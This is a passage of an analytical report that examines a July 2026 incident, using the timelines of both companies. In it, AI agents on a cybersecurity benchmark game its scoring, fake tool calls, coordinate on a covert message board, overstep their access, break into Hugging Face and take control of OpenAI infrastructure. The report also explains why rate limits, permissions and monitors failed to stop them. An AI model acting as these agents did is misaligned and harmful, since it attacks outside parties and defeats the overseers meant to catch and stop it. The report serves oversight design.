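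*Builder, Defender, Breaker* hypothesizes that when an agent takes many actions, checking a sample of pre-approved ones will catch more errors than approving each one. An experiment would refute this if people who approve each action caught just as many errors when the volume rose. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment favours the hypothesis, but nobody in that experiment audited a sample, and the company reported results by the number of earlier requests rather than by how fast they arrived.

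A better test would use people working on their own projects. Some would approve or reject each action at 5, 20 or 60 requests an hour, and others would audit a sample and reverse any mistakes they found. The researchers would plant the same errors for everyone and measure how much harm remained at the end. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors at 5 requests an hour and 15% at 60, slowing the agent would be worthwhile for many tasks, and a company could use the results to choose its rate limit. If they caught about 15% at every speed, they would not be using the extra time a slower agent gave them.

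## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: agent speed against human response

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. OpenAI's staff had received one alert about agents in the same test two weeks earlier and another six days earlier. The incident therefore allows a comparison of how fast agents gained access and how fast people responded outside a simulation or staged experiment.

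Almost everything known about OpenAI's response comes from the company's own technical report, published in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did but excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so it can't confirm the company's account of its own decisions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They relied on AI agents to read most of the material, so many of their figures are approximate. Those agents ran on one of the models involved in the attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report.

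### A test that gave agents a reason to cheat

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with the filters on.

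The test includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and began leaving messages for one another on a server meant only to supply software packages. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

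Most agents don't work under these conditions. OpenAI reports that in its own preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell by more than 99% when they were given the instructions and software that its coding customers use. Even if that figure is wrong, the incident is better evidence about response times than about how often agents misbehave.

### From the first alert to containment

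All times below are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the package server late the night before | After a second alert, responders discovered that agents had administrator access, took the server offline and revoked their credentials |
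| 7 July | Began new runs | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Recorded no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 19 July | Gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

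On 27 June the responders knew which test the activity came from and that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator access to that server the day before, and they kept it until 5 July. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue.

The response on 5 July was much stronger, and a rebuilt server was running by early the next morning. But according to OpenAI, incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about and paused its tests for about two days. It then restarted them without understanding that the agents were working together.

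OpenAI dates its first containment measures to 20 July, although its timeline shows responders stopping runs the previous afternoon. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

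### How fast the agents moved

The agents first ran a command on one of Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI says they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together) in under 13 hours. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, puts the theft of a credential that opened several clusters at 22:43 that evening, about six and a half hours after the first command.

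Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages about 2.7 actions a minute over 6,466 minutes. The true rate was probably higher, because the count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

The daily rate also varied widely around the average. noze reports 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, or about 0.8 and 5.3 a minute. Bursts within a day could have been much faster.

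Even 5.3 actions a minute is only slightly above the support agent's limit of 5 a minute in earlier examples. The agents didn't need to act extraordinarily fast, because they could try many approaches at once and share whatever worked. Hugging Face said most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them where hundreds of other agents could use them.

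Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems had raised signals during the attack, but the company hadn't ranked them as serious enough or put them together in time. It might therefore have been able to respond sooner, though noze's summary doesn't give the timing of the signals. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

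### Time that was lacking and time that went unused

OpenAI had about two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first command on Hugging Face's servers, at least 25 times as long as the agents needed to spread across the clusters. A limit on the agents' speed would have added to those two weeks, but the staff had already decided to let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

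Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI could have started another run with the same model. But it would have given staff a reason to inspect the package server, where they would probably have found the administrator access eight days sooner.

After the tests resumed, the problem was instead that OpenAI's staff didn't know anything was wrong. OpenAI records no alert for eleven and a half days, from 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet, to 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only the next day.

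No practical rate limit could have made up for such slow detection. Nearly 12 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and when the first runs were stopped. By the b + rT rule, limiting the whole group to 100 outside actions in that time, with a burst allowance of 20, would have required a rate of about one action every three and a half hours.

Speed mattered most on 19 July, because OpenAI's staff had an alert and were working on it while the agents continued:

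- After 2 hours 40 minutes, agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords.
- After 3 hours 56 minutes, they had full control of one of the underlying machines.
- After 4 hours 45 minutes, an agent had created a new administrator account.
- After 5 hours 34 minutes, responders began stopping the runs.

If the agents had worked at half the speed after the alert, they would have taken only the first of these steps before the responders acted. Responding in half the time would have had the same effect. This estimate is rough because the agents were already partway through their work at 12:03, but this is the period of the incident in which slowing them would most clearly have helped.

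All three alerts and most of the attack came on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI doesn't link its decisions to weekend staffing. Even so, a company that calculates its response time from weekday drills could set its limits far too high.

### Which limits would have held

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues tested how the limits described in earlier sections would have worked in this incident, so the conclusions below are inferences about what might have happened.

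#### Limits on speed

A rate limit on each agent would probably have done very little to slow the attack. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 averaged about 25 of the 17,600 actions each, or roughly one every four hours. Some agents must have done far more, but a limit of 5 actions a minute per agent would have allowed the group 3,500 a minute.

A shared limit of 5 actions a minute would have held the group to 7,200 actions on 11 July instead of 7,677. A much lower limit might have delayed the attack considerably, because the agents had to make so many failed attempts. Nobody knows how few actions would have been enough for the attack, so it is impossible to tell how low the limit needed to be. OpenAI would also have had to enforce the limit on every route out of its network, because the agents ran many of their commands from someone else's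 computer.

On 4 July the agents sent so many requests that the package server stopped working, and staff discovered the administrator access while restoring it. An ordinary overload limit that kept the server running could have left the agents unnoticed for longer, unless it also alerted someone when it took effect.

A limit on outgoing data would have made little difference. The largest file whose size OpenAI reported was 731 megabytes, which would take about ten minutes to copy at 10 megabits a second.

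#### Limits on numbers

Caps on sub-agents wouldn't have restricted this group, because it grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had already started. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in parallel. According to Wijk and colleagues, 53 had posted on the main message board three hours after its first message, and 76 after six hours. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

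Running fewer agents at once would have left fewer to recruit. But messages stayed on the server after the agents that wrote them had stopped, so agents running one after another could still have worked together. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access.

A large group of agents stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has established why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity on the message board then fell sharply, which suggests that stopping a few important agents can disrupt a much larger group. However, the agents had failed to find what they were searching for at Hugging Face, so activity might have fallen anyway. The remaining agents still copied some of the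 company's source code the next day.

#### Budgets

OpenAI gave the agents different token budgets for reasoning, and some could run for days. It found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. An agent that works for longer has more chances to find the board and more time to run out of legitimate ideas, so smaller budgets would probably have reduced participation. They would also have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do with as much effort as possible.

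Individual budgets wouldn't have limited the group's work in the same way. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then directed hundreds of others. Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help the rest. OpenAI would have needed a budget for the whole test as well as one for each agent.

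An easier step would have been to remove the tasks that no model had solved. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

#### Staged permissions

OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same credential for the package server, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Staged grants can't work when agents share a credential. OpenAI couldn't give one agent more access as it proved reliable, or take access away from another, without doing the same to every agent using that credential.

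Separate credentials wouldn't have been enough, though. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but agents had a new message board by 8 July. No staged system at OpenAI could have counted the Hugging Face credentials either, because the agents found them on the public internet.

Narrow permissions stopped one agent at Hugging Face. It obtained temporary credentials for a single machine, but the system blocked it from viewing the wider cluster and the secrets stored there. The credential stolen at 22:43 on 11 July had no such restriction. According to noze, a configuration error had given that credential administrator rights across several clusters, so whoever held it had those rights immediately, without having to gain access in stages.

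Requiring approval only for destructive actions would have missed much of the attack, because most of the harm came from reading and copying. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they asked for a simulation instead of the real change. A rule that treats reading as safe because it changes nothing would also have let the agents read passwords. Once an agent has copied a password, the company can't delete the copy and can only replace the password.

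### OpenAI's new response rules

After the incident, OpenAI expanded a monitoring system that examines agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI describes these rules for responding to it:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI calls this a goal.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
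- If the paged teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI was still developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It hadn't specified how long the system would wait.

If both 30-minute periods had run in full on 19 July, staff would have paused the agents at about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. This assumes that the new rules covered that kind of alert and that the pause reached every relevant run. OpenAI was also developing a tool to halt every test of a given type across the company.

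The change in the default matters more than the number of minutes. On 27 June, staff let the run continue even though they knew the activity was real. Under the new rules, they would have to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. The same mistake could still happen, because a responder might call an alert false if it comes from a hacking test in which agents are supposed to attack things. OpenAI plans to define which behaviours require escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may decide to pause or restart a test.

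OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this assessment of its own system after it knew what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned remedies and had not seen OpenAI's report before its publication. The page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had already had a warning two weeks ahead.

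OpenAI doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose it watches 20,000 agents and wrongly flags one in a thousand each day. Staff would have 20 false alarms a day to investigate, which would take ten hours at 30 minutes each. The rule could overload its reviewers, or cause so many pauses that researchers would press for a higher threshold.

The monitor also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and monitoring would be less reliable if agents could alter those logs.

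Automatic termination would limit how long an alert could go unanswered, which would be most useful at night and on weekends. It would not have stopped the run on 27 June, because staff responded to that alert and decided to let the run continue.
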